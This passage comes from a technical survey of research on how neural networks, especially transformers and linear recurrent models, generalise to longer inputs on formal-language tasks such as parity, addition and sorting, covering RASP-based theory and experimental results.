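The DeepMind experiments fixed many choices, including the form of the answer, how positions were numbered, the arithmetic inside the recurrent state and the number of layers. Later researchers changed these choices in turn. An ordinary transformer still fails on parity after most of these changes, but the ranking of architectures on other tasks is much less stable.

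### Networks that accept or reject strings

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, but Delétang and colleagues trained networks to turn one string into another. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues trained networks to accept or reject strings from 18 languages, most of them versions of Delétang and colleagues' tasks. In Binary Addition, for example, the network reads a complete sum such as 110+01=10100, written with the least significant digit first, and decides whether it is correct.

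Random strings are too easy to reject as negative examples, because almost none of them look like a sum. The team therefore drew half of the negative examples at random and made the other half by applying a few random edits to correct strings. They used a membership test to discard any string that still belonged to the language.

Every network had five layers and about 64,000 parameters, and was trained on a fixed set of 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols. The test strings had up to 500 symbols. The team ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, a validation set of strings of up to 40 symbols determined when training stopped, so nothing favoured a rule that works on longer strings. In the second, the validation strings had up to 80 symbols. The table shows accuracy in per cent, as the average of ten runs for the first version and the best of 40 runs for the second. Guessing would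 get 50%.

| Language | Transformer, average | RNN, average | LSTM, average | Transformer, best | RNN, best | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 99 | 60 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 56 | 71 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Cycle Navigation | 84 | 93 | 90 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Nested brackets, depth up to 3 | 70 | 95 | 91 | 82 | 100 | 98 |
| Binary Addition | 64 | 74 | 74 | 88 | 92 | 92 |
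| Bucket Sort | 63 | 84 | 69 | 88 | 96 | 83 |

The transformer failed on parity in both formats. Recurrent networks could solve it in both, though their average scores show that many runs did not. None of the three architectures reached a perfect score on any context-sensitive language in either format.

Other results changed. On Even Pairs the transformer now has the best average, although a transformer with the same sine and cosine encoding scored only 50.9% in the string-to-string runs of Ruoss and colleagues. On Bucket Sort the plain RNN did better than the LSTM, whereas in the DeepMind version the LSTM solved the task and the RNN scored 27.9%. Butoi and colleagues suggest that their RNN benefited from several layers, a different activation function and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), none of which gives the network a new kind of memory.

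High scores in this format can also be misleading. On Binary Addition, the RNN and LSTM misjudged only strings that had the form of a sum but the wrong result. A network that checked the form but did no arithmetic would make the same mistakes, and it would score 92% if 8% of the test strings were of this kind. Similarly, all three architectures stopped at 93% on Cycle Navigation because they accepted well-formed strings with the wrong final position. Larger models, more training data and more of these difficult examples did not help.

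Earlier theoretical work had constructed a transformer that recognises nested brackets of bounded depth, but the best trained transformer reached 82%. If the construction carries over to transformers of this size, training produced the wrong rule even though the network could express the right one. The sample of 10,000 strings may also have been too small. The DeepMind experiments avoided this problem by drawing new strings at every step.

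### Scoring a network by how little data it needs

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, made the amount of training data part of the score. They trained each network on 1,000/b strings from a language, then tested it on the 1,000 × b strings that follow the longest training string in order of length. A network's index is the largest b at which it passes, so an index of 10 means that 100 training strings were enough for it to pass on 10,000 longer ones.

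The networks learn by predicting the next symbol in correct strings only. The correct probabilities can depend on the length of the string, so for languages such as a's followed by the same number of b's, Lan and colleagues scored only the steps where the next symbol is certain. In that language, after the first b, the network must predict b until the counts match, and then the end of the string.

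With an error allowance of 0.5%, all four networks in the study reached an index of 10 on this language. When the team allowed no errors, the LSTM and an LSTM with a stack scored below 1, and a network with a more flexible external memory scored 1. The allowance makes this difference because, on a string with 1,000 b's, a network that always predicts another b is wrong only at the end, so it is 99.9% accurate without counting.

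The fourth network kept its index of 10. Its training minimises the bits needed to describe the network plus the bits needed to describe the data with the network's help, so it explicitly favours short rules. This total does not vary smoothly with the parameters, so an evolutionary search replaces gradient descent. The search used 100 strings with at most 20 a's and found a network with one hidden unit that works as a counter. This network made no errors up to 35,000 a's, where the team stopped the test.

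The method also got perfect results on two of the other five languages, with indexes of 4 and 2, but it failed on the remaining three. Earlier work had shown that the search sometimes misses networks that people can build by hand and that score better on its objective. So a good inductive bias evidently helps little if the optimiser cannot find the rule it favours.

A low index does not prove that an architecture cannot generalise. LSTMs can represent an unlimited counter, and in an older experiment that Lan and colleagues cite, an LSTM trained on 16,000 strings with up to 30 a's handled strings with 1,000 a's. The LSTMs in the benchmark did not learn such a counter from training sets of up to 1,000 strings, while the short-rule network learned one from 100 strings.

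### Drawing position labels from a longer range

The random position labels of Ruoss and colleagues make the labels of long test strings familiar without any training on longer strings. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a largest label L that is well above any length the network will meet. They used 2,048.
2. For a training batch with strings of length n, draw n different whole numbers between 1 and L.
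3. Sort the numbers and give the smallest to the first symbol, the next to the second symbol, and so on.
4. Draw new numbers for every batch, and use the same procedure in testing.

A string of five symbols might get the labels 112, 340, 871, 1203 and 1990, and a different set in the next batch. The label values carry no information about the task, so the network has to rely on their order. Over many batches, training covers labels from the whole range, so a test string of 500 symbols contains no new labels.

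The average score across the 15 DeepMind tasks rose by 12.0 percentage points, based on the best encoding of each kind for each task. The largest gain, from 56.5% to 100%, was on Missing Duplicate, in which the network fills a gap in a string that repeats itself. The number of tasks above 90% rose from two (Even Pairs and Bucket Sort) to four, adding Missing Duplicate and Reverse String.

Eleven tasks stayed unsolved. Duplicate String reached 75.1%, Cycle Navigation 73.6% and Binary Addition 64.5%, while parity, binary multiplication and square roots remained within four points of chance. Unfamiliar labels were therefore a real cause of failure on some tasks and a minor one on others. Ruoss and colleagues say that networks may also fail because attention becomes less sharply focused as strings grow, a problem their method does not address.

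The method also requires a known limit on the length of test inputs. In effect, it adds the position labels of long strings to the training distribution, but the network still has to generalise to their other properties. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) replaces the whole-number labels with random continuous values and reports better length generalisation with several standard encodings.

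### Why parity needs a state that can change sign

An RNN or LSTM must finish one update before it starts the next, which makes training on long sequences slow. Linear recurrent networks leave out the nonlinear function in the update, so a computer can calculate all the states in parallel. They include state-space models such as Mamba. In the simplest case the state is a single number:

$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1}, \qquad h_0 = 1$$

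The factor a_t depends only on the current symbol. If a_t is −1 when the symbol is a one and 1 when it is a zero, the state after t symbols is (−1)^k, where k is the number of ones. The sign of the state therefore gives the parity for inputs of any length.

Most designs restricted a_t to values between 0 and 1 to keep the state from growing without bound. The state then never changes sign. On a string of t ones it equals a^t, which stays at 1 if a is 1 and otherwise shrinks towards zero. With a = ½ the state records the number of ones as 2^(−t), but a computer with a fixed number of digits eventually rounds it to zero. From that point the network gives the same answer for every longer string of ones, while the correct answer keeps alternating.

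Real models also add a term b to the update, but this does not help when a is positive. On a run of ones, h_(t+1) − h_t = a(h_t − h_(t−1)), so the state always moves in the same direction. It approaches a limit or grows until it exceeds the range of available numbers. With a = −1 and b = 1, a state that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended this argument to states that are lists of numbers. A matrix then replaces the single factor a, and the argument applies to its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales certain directions. They proved that a network with finite precision can solve parity at every length only if some eigenvalue is negative or complex.

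Their remedy requires no extra computation. Wherever Mamba uses a factor s between 0 and 1, they use 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, a linear network whose matrix mixes the numbers in the state. They trained the networks on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

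| Network | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Changing a number's sign twice restores the original number, so sign changes can track parity but cannot count modulo 5. Counting modulo 5 requires the state to go round a cycle of five, which a rotation can produce. Mamba cannot rotate its state because it multiplies each number in it separately by a real factor. DeltaNet with the wider range can reflect its state, and two reflections in different mirrors make a rotation.

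The same geometry explains the results of Grazzi and colleagues on a harder problem, tracking the order of five objects as the input rearranges them. Swapping two objects is one reflection. When the input contained only swaps, a one-layer DeltaNet learned the task fully. An arbitrary rearrangement of five objects can require four swaps, and when the input contained arbitrary rearrangements, no model was correct throughout sequences of even 30. When the team spread each rearrangement over four input symbols, a five-layer DeltaNet extrapolated well to about 50 rearrangements.

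Unlike new position labels, this change affects what the network can represent. The theorem assumes exact multiplication, however, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes a network with no negative eigenvalues that can alternate because its matrix products are rounded. In its experiments, trained networks of this kind also succeeded on tasks with updates such as x = x + 5, which belong to the same class as modular counting.

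The same work tested commercial language models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families. They did well when each update gave a variable a new value. When updates used a variable's old value or swapped variables, the models lost much of their accuracy as sequences grew, and their accuracy fell to almost zero on the hardest problems.

Researchers have begun to use the wider range in language models. Grazzi and colleagues used it to train DeltaNet models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which were about as good as the originals on general text and better on code and mathematics. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), DeltaNet with the wider range learned to track variables from recordings of Python sessions that only occasionally printed their values. Transformers failed even when the values were printed often. However, a linear network's state has a fixed size,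 which limits how much the network can recall from a long text, as *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes.

### Errors that a linear state cannot correct

A network that can represent the rule, and has roughly learned it, must still carry it out over hundreds of steps. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, show why this is difficult for linear updates. Two ones in a row leave the parity unchanged, so an exact network must return its "even" state c₀ and its "odd" state c₁ to where they were. If the combined update is F(h) = Ah + b, then F(c₀) = c₀ and F(c₁) = c₁, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

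$$A(c_0 - c_1) = c_0 - c_1$$

A small error in the direction from one state to the other therefore also comes back unchanged. The network cannot shrink this error, so further errors add to it until the two states are indistinguishable. A nonlinear update can avoid this by pulling every nearby state back towards the correct one.

The networks were trained on sequences of up to 60 symbols. The table gives the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy was still at least 90%, for the better of the one-layer and two-layer versions.

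| Network | Update | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Rearranging three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | linear | 60 | 60 | not learned |
| Mamba with negative factors | linear | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | linear | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Linear RNN with input-dependent gates | linear | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Plain RNN | nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The linear networks mostly fail beyond the training length, while the nonlinear one does not fail within the tested range. The gated linear RNN also reached length 1,000 on two tasks, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how soon the errors will matter. Chung and colleagues could predict this from the trained networks by measuring when the spread within each state reaches half the distance between states. The older DeepMind result for recurrent networks thus holds best for the slow, nonlinear designs that language-model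 builders have largely abandoned.

*The Automaton Underneath* (2026) identifies an obstacle other than drift in linear networks built from reflections. Some of these networks started with parameters that solve the task exactly and with the additive term b at zero. Further training enlarged b and left them unable to handle longer inputs. In networks of the smallest sufficient size, setting b to zero after ordinary training restored exact tracking in 18 of 20 runs. These networks do not need b to represent the rule, so this was a failure of selection, in which training found the correct mechanism but also added a harmful one.

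### Transformers that repeat a block

A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, so unlike an ordinary transformer, it can take more steps on longer inputs. The Universal Transformer of 2018 already worked this way.

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, made the number of repetitions depend on the length of the problem. For parity, each repetition could move the input one place along and combine the next bit with the running answer, so a string of n bits takes n repetitions. The network gets no examples of these intermediate results, but it must have the right answer after 12 repetitions for a 12-bit string and after 13 for a 13-bit string. Because each repetition uses the same block, a step that works for all these lengths is a natural solution.

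After training on strings of up to 20 bits, the network was almost perfect on parity beyond 40 bits. It was also almost perfect on copying and binary addition with inputs ten symbols longer than any in training, where ordinary transformers failed. A version that always repeated the block 20 times did worse, so reusing the block was not enough alone. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined the internal computations of looped transformers trained on chains of up to 12 facts and found that one of them applied the same computation at later positions too.

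The designers supplied one important fact about the algorithm, its number of steps, both during training and in the main tests. Fan and colleagues also tried letting the network keep running and choosing the repetition with the highest confidence. This worked well when they averaged the confidence over a whole test set. When they chose a repetition for each input separately, it worked less well on tasks where the output keeps changing after the network has reached the right answer.

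### An exact transformer with 280 parameters

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, went much further in building the algorithm into the network. Their model, from IBM Research, evaluates expressions with brackets. Given ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), it first replaces the two innermost brackets with their values, leaving (1 AND 1), which it evaluates in a second pass. An expression with d levels of brackets takes d passes.

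The version for Boolean logic has 280 learnable parameters. The team trained it from random parameters on expressions with only one or two levels, and nine of ten runs found an exact solution. The successful models made no errors on 100 test expressions at each depth from 3 to 30. Larger versions did equally well on arithmetic modulo 10, with 924 parameters, and on ListOps, a benchmark of nested list operations, with 4,416. The longest ListOps input had 41,389 tokens. The proof that the method is correct at any depth applies to parameters the team set by hand, so the evidence for the trained models comes from these tests.

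The architecture contains most of the algorithm. It computes a running count of brackets, selects the deepest ones, keeps separate brackets from influencing one another, writes each result back into the expression and stops when no brackets remain. The network has to learn which symbols open and close a bracket, which symbols to combine, and what each operation returns.

That last part is a small table. There are only ten innermost Boolean expressions, two with NOT and four each with AND and OR. For the arithmetic task there are 200, because two operations apply to 100 pairs of digits. Expressions with a single level of brackets contain every case the learned table has to cover, and the built-in loop handles deeper nesting. So even when the inputs are far outside the training distribution, as they are at depth 30, the learned parts only receive subproblems from within it.

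Without the built-in structure, looped transformers generalised poorly to deeper expressions. Ito and colleagues trained standard looped transformers on the same expressions and told them the correct number of passes. On Boolean expressions with three levels, those that had learned the training depths scored between 50% and 61%, where guessing gets 50%. On arithmetic and ListOps, only one run in five learned the training depths, and those runs also failed on deeper expressions.

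The built-in structure also restricts the model to problems in which every operation has its own brackets and the order of the operands does not matter. Order must not matter because the attention step only adds up the symbols inside a bracket. Subtraction would be ambiguous, since 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 contain the same symbols. The present design also cannot do long addition, because each carry depends on the digits before it.

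## Predicting which algorithms transformers extend to longer inputs

The Chomsky hierarchy was a poor guide to the transformer's results in the DeepMind experiments. A ranking of tasks for transformers would have to start from what attention does well, such as comparing many positions at once and averaging over them. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) took a first step towards this by introducing RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Later researchers used restricted versions of RASP to predict which tasks a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve on longer ones. Experiments have largely supported their predictions, although the theory behind them concerns idealised learners.

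### Programs that run on attention

A RASP program takes a sequence and returns a sequence of the same length, using two kinds of operation. One applies a function to each position separately. The other imitates attention. Each position compares its own value (the query) with a value at every position (the key) and selects the positions that pass a test such as "equal" or "greater than". It then averages a third value over the selected positions. In a model that generates text, a position can select only itself and earlier positions. RASP has no loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

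RASP also contains programs that a transformer could represent but would be unlikely to learn. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) therefore restricts it to a version called RASP-L, for "learnable". Numbers in RASP-L are small integers, and a program may only compare position numbers or move one position forwards or back. Full RASP lets a program halve a position number, for instance to find the middle of the input. Position labels that support halving among 20 positions would probably not support it among 50.

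Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short inputs is likely to extend to longer ones under three conditions:

- A single transformer can represent the rule at every length.
- The rule has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough to exclude any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The conjecture rests on a simple model of inductive bias, in which training finds the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. This model resembles the shortest-rule learner in the theory of recursive language models, except that it measures simplicity by program length in a language built from operations transformers can perform. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the model predicts behaviour, not that a trained network's weights resemble a translated program.

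One of their experiments shows why the choice of language matters. They trained a transformer to decide whether a string of 20 bits was all ones. The last five bits were always ones in training, so "all 20 bits are ones" and "the first 15 bits are ones" fitted the data equally well. On new strings with a single zero among the last five bits, the transformer was right every time. A theory that favours low-degree polynomials predicts the opposite, because ignoring the five constant bits gives a polynomial of lower degree. But in RASP-L, searching the whole string for a zero takes one line, while skipping the last five positions takes more code.

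### Counting, copying and parity

In the counting task, the prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. A short program can do this. If the model has written nothing yet, it writes the first number in the prompt. If the last number it wrote equals the second number in the prompt, it stops. Otherwise, it writes the last number plus one.

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on runs of up to 50 consecutive numbers, and the models were nearly perfect on runs of 100. When the maximum training length was 60 or more, they were nearly perfect up to 150. Every number had its own token and the training runs started and ended anywhere in the range, so the models had already seen each number followed by its successor, and only the length of the run was new. When the team replaced the correct run with random numbers, the models still almost always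 added one to the last number, as the program would. Most errors on long runs came from stopping too early.

The table gives results for all seven tasks. An answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right.

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | yes | 50 | near perfect at 100 |
| Most frequent symbol | yes | 10 | median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
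| Copying, all symbols different | yes | 40 | perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | yes | 35 | strong at 50 |
| Copying, only two symbols | none found | various | fails at 50 |
| Addition | none found | various | no better than chance with 5 extra symbols |
| Parity | none found | various | no better than chance with 5 extra symbols |

The two copying tasks differ only in whether symbols repeat. If none do, the model can search the input for the symbol it has just written and write the one that follows. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head, and transformers learn it reliably. In a string of a's and b's, the symbol just written occurs in many places, so the model has to know exactly which position in the input it has reached. RASP-L does not allow the position arithmetic this requires.

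For parity, the natural algorithm loops through the string, updating a running answer. A parallel algorithm can instead count the ones and check whether the total is even, but longer strings produce totals that never appeared in training. Unfamiliar position labels cannot explain the failures on longer strings, because Zhou and colleagues packed several examples into each training text and shifted them at random, so training covered every label. Fan and colleagues later showed that parity, copying and addition all have short programs when RASP-L includes a loop, which fits the success of their looped transformers on these tasks.

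A scratchpad can also supply the loop, because the model runs once for each symbol it writes. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, this helped only when each step was easy for a transformer. In one test, they labelled each bit of the input with a letter, so that 00110 became "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0", and the model wrote "+ c − d +". At each step, it only had to find the next 1, write its letter and reverse the last sign. Every run trained on strings of up to 40 bits was perfect at 50 bits. With a different scratchpad, in which the model wrote the sum of the bits modulo 10 before the answer, no run generalised significantly to that length.

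These results support the conjecture, but most of the tests went only moderately beyond the training lengths, much less far than the DeepMind tests. "None found" also depends on the skill of the people looking for a program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises another doubt, that a short program might exist without being easy to learn, because a large transformer with random initial parameters probably mixes many computations together.

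### C-RASP and a guarantee in the limit

Proving that a task has no program requires a language with an exact definition, such as C-RASP (short for counting RASP). A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far where a statement holds, add, subtract and compare such counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not".

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program that recognises balanced brackets nested at most four deep. At every position, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. It accepts the string if this difference always stays between 0 and 4 and is 0 at the end.

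Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, added two kinds of information about position. A program may use periodic information, such as whether a position is even, and local information, such as whether the previous symbol is an a. They then proved that an idealised learner extends every C-RASP task to longer inputs. For each length n, the learner works as follows:

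1. It considers all transformers with room for n positions in which position labels have the same effect wherever the input starts.
2. It keeps those that give the correct output on every string of up to n/2 symbols.
3. From these it picks one whose penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The penalty increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights, and the amount of attention that depends only on position.

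The last part of the penalty discourages attention between distant positions that never appeared together in training. Ordinary training has no such term, but Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random initialisation has a similar effect in wide networks.

If the task has a C-RASP program, there is a length N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, every transformer chosen in this way from training strings of up to n/2 symbols is correct on all strings of up to n symbols. The proof relies on the penalty, which leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some finite length, as the rule "parity of the first 40 symbols" does at length 41. Once the training strings are long enough to include all of these first mistakes, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem proves that N₀ exists but does not give its size.

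Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks fall outside the guarantee. Suppose Alice sees the first half of a string and Bob the second half. For any algorithm the guarantee covers, Alice can send Bob everything he needs in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, because attention computes totals and averages, which take few digits to write down. But to copy an arbitrary string, or to check that two halves match, Bob needs all of Alice's symbols. The learner can still fit such a task at each length, but its transformers must keep growing in size, weights or precision as the inputs get longer, so they never converge to one algorithm.

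The researchers trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Across eight algorithmic tasks, the transformers succeeded on the longer inputs when a C-RASP program existed for the task and failed when none did. The researchers also tested 17 regular languages from an earlier benchmark, all of which LSTMs handle well. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages, and transformers generalised to longer strings on all 13. They proved that the other four have no such program, and transformers failed on those. Other measures of difficulty, including the standard ones for regular languages, predicted the results much less well.

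This record is better than the Chomsky hierarchy's for transformers, though the test was somewhat favourable. The team tried increasingly complex training settings until one performed well at lengths up to 100, so they used longer strings to choose the settings. Like the best runs in the DeepMind study, the results therefore show that training can find a solution that works on longer inputs, but not how often it does. The original theorem also does not rule out success on tasks without a C-RASP program, so predictions of failure do not follow from it.

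### Why parity is hard

The proof that C-RASP cannot express parity begins with strings of only a's. Without information about positions, each count in a program eventually grows at a constant rate or stops growing as the string gets longer. A comparison between such counts can change its result only a limited number of times. Beyond some length, the program therefore accepts all strings of a's or rejects them all, but the correct answer for parity changes with each added a.

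Periodic information would solve this special case, since the last position is even exactly when the number of a's is even. But padding the string with b's can place all the a's far apart and at the same point in the period. Positional information then no longer helps the program distinguish an odd number of a's from an even one, so the first argument applies again.

Another explanation is based on sensitivity, the number of symbols in an input that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. Flipping any bit changes a string's parity, so for parity a 500-bit string has a sensitivity of 500, the highest possible. If the question is instead whether most bits are ones, a string with 300 ones and 200 zeros has a sensitivity of 0.

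Attention is poorly suited to highly sensitive functions. As in Cycle Navigation, flipping one of n symbols changes an equally weighted average by only 1/n, but for parity this small change must reverse the answer. Small errors in the weights can therefore make the answer wrong. Suppose a network's estimate of the number of ones is 1% too high. With 20 ones the error is 0.2, and rounding to the nearest whole number still gives the correct parity, but with 250 ones the error is 2.5, and rounding is no longer reliable. Only a very narrow range of weights works for long strings, and training on short strings does little to move the network into that range.

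Experiments suggest that transformers tend not to learn such functions, even at the training lengths. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Bhattamishra and others that transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a transformer without a scratchpad could not fit even the training strings for parity. However, *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* predicts that some ordinary transformer can learn the parity of a whole string, so the bias towards low sensitivity may not be absolute.

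A transformer can represent parity at any fixed length. But Yang and colleagues describe C-RASP, which cannot express parity, as equivalent to transformers that use a fixed number of digits outside attention, so no such transformer computes parity at every length. Transformers thus appear to fail on parity for two separate reasons: they cannot represent it over unlimited lengths, and training is biased against it even on short strings.

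Sensitivity does not account for every failure. One of the four regular languages without a program consists of strings over a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is a b. In a typical long string, changing one symbol would very rarely change the answer. A recurrent network only needs to remember the latest a or b. The task is harder for a transformer because that symbol can be any distance away, and counting symbols is not enough to determine which came last.

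### How long the training strings must be

The guarantee of Huang and colleagues would be more useful if one could calculate N₀ in advance. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen and colleagues found upper limits on the training length needed for C-RASP programs with one level of counting, and for some with two. For example, the idealised learner needs strings whose length grows only with the square of the largest constant its programs may use to learn to tell whether a string has more a's than b's.

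Yang and colleagues proved that no general method can compute, from the sizes of two programs, a length N by which any difference between them must have appeared, even for programs with just two levels of counting. With such a method, one could decide whether any two of these programs accept the same strings by testing every string of up to N symbols, but no algorithm can decide this in general.

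But C-RASP programs can encode equations in whole numbers. For x · y = z, one program accepts only strings whose numbers of x's, y's and z's solve the equation, and it accepts at least one such string for every solution. Comparing this program with one that accepts nothing would show whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations, which settled Hilbert's tenth problem. The required training length must therefore grow faster than any function a computer can calculate.

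This worst-case result rules out a general formula for calculating a sufficient training length from the size of the program. Such a length still exists for each task with a program, and it can be short for simple tasks.

Real computers use a fixed number of digits everywhere, including in attention. Under that restriction, Yang and colleagues did find a limit, which grows exponentially with the size of the program, and proved that some programs need strings that long. But a transformer with fixed precision throughout is less expressive. It cannot compare counts of unlimited size, so when string length is unbounded, it cannot decide whether a string has more a's than b's.

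### A few long strings or many short ones

Experimenters have a limited number of strings, each of limited length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) consider both limits together in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, connecting length generalisation to the finite-sample bounds of learning theory. They study transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding, which behave like finite automata that never return to a state once they have left it.

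A learned transformer and the correct one can be combined into a single automaton of this kind, with one state meaning that the two have disagreed. If every path through the automaton changes state at most C times, any disagreement shows up on some string of at most C symbols, so two transformers that agree on all of those strings agree on all strings.

Random training strings may not reach the revealing states, because many symbols leave the automaton where it is. With an alphabet of s symbols, each random symbol has a chance of at least 1/s of moving it on. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a success chance of 1/s. After training on N random strings of up to K symbols, the error on random strings of up to any greater length satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

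$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a(K)}$$

The quantity B depends on δ and on the sizes of the two transformers. With an alphabet of 2 symbols and C = 15, a(K) is 1/32,768 at K = 15, because all 15 trials must succeed, and about 0.57 at K = 30. Doubling the length of the training strings from 15 to 30 therefore reduces the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of almost 19,000. Doubling the length again, to 60, reduces that number by less than half, and beyond that length it is better to collect more strings than longer ones.

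Henry and colleagues also prove that for some tasks the error does depend on length and sample size in this way. Their experiments, including a test on strings five times longer than those in training, support the prediction. The formulas for C are less practical. One grows exponentially with the width of an attention head and the other very steeply with the size of the alphabet, so they give enormous lengths for a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The theory's more useful result is that, beyond a certain point, no realistic number of short training strings can replace a few longer ones.

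### What chain of thought adds

Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that fixed-depth circuits of majority-vote gates can solve. A chain of thought lets it simulate any Turing machine in principle, but the proofs show only that suitable parameters exist. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask whether a transformer could learn such a simulation from short examples and still carry it out correctly on longer ones.

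They use the idealised learner of Huang and colleagues and require every step of the chain to have a C-RASP program. If the model writes with a fixed, finite set of symbols, every yes-or-no problem it can solve this way lies in TC⁰, so requiring guaranteed length generalisation removes the extra power of chain of thought.

Some benefit remains, because TC⁰ is larger than C-RASP. Parity is in TC⁰, and a C-RASP program can write a chain that solves it. The program alternates between "even" and "odd" until the chain has one more symbol than the input has ones, and the last symbol is the answer. For the input 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd". Each step only compares two counts, so no step is as sensitive as parity. But theorists believe that evaluating nested Boolean formulas and tracking rearrangements of five objects both lie outside TC⁰.

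A learner of this kind has two difficulties in simulating a Turing machine. It has to refer to arbitrary cells on the tape, which resembles copying a string with repeated symbols, and find the latest value written in a cell, which resembles finding the last symbol other than e. Kraus and colleagues overcome both by changing the format. They give every cell a signpost, a unique symbol that serves as its address, and record changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and its record reads "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1". The cell has changed to 1 twice and back to 0 once, so the model can work out by counting that it now holds 1, without knowing which change came last.

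Under an extended version of the idealised learner, a transformer using this format can learn to simulate any Turing machine at greater lengths than in training. The chain grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. But longer problems need more tape cells and therefore more signposts, so the set of symbols must grow without limit. The letters in Zhou and colleagues' parity scratchpad are a small example of signposts.

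Trained transformers behaved broadly as the theory suggests. Models trained from random parameters did not extend their chains of thought to longer problems on parity, Boolean formulas and rearrangements, but signposts and records of changes improved the results. These formats also helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The failure on parity shows that even when a suitable chain of thought exists, the model has to learn from examples in the right format.

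### Two sorting algorithms from the same data

All these theories leave open which rule gradient descent will learn when several fit the training data. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) comes somewhat closer to ordinary training by analysing transformers of unlimited width. Under certain assumptions, such a transformer cannot master a task whose solution takes much more than T² steps on inputs of size T, even with a small amount of further training at larger sizes. In the paper's experiments, transformers mastered sorting, string matching and an induction-head task, but failed to parse a grammar, as this limit on running time predicts. They also failed to find shortest paths, a task within the limit, so a low running time does not guarantee success.

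By every measure so far, sorting should extend to longer inputs. It has a one-line RASP-L program, and a single attention layer is enough for it. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026), two-layer transformers nevertheless learned two different methods from the same examples. Most of the experiments used lists of 16 different whole numbers, which every network sorted perfectly. When the team removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted the lists perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to almost zero.

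Only the networks that used both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly. In one set of 100 runs with numbers from 1 to 128, just 26% of the networks learned this two-layer method. The runs differed only in their random initial parameters, so neither expressivity nor the data can explain why some networks learned it and others didn't.

Gatmiry and colleagues trace the failure to numbers that lie close together. A list of 16 numbers between 1 and 128 has an average gap of about 7.6 between sorted neighbours. In a list of 64 numbers the average gap is about 2, and in a list of all 128 every gap is 1. One-layer networks cannot sort even a short list of consecutive numbers. The chance that 16 random numbers in this range are consecutive is about 1 in 10¹⁸, and training used only about 250 million lists, so this weakness had practically no effect on the training loss. In two-layer networks,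 the first layer deals mainly with small gaps and the second with larger ones. The first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number, which leaves fewer candidates to compare.

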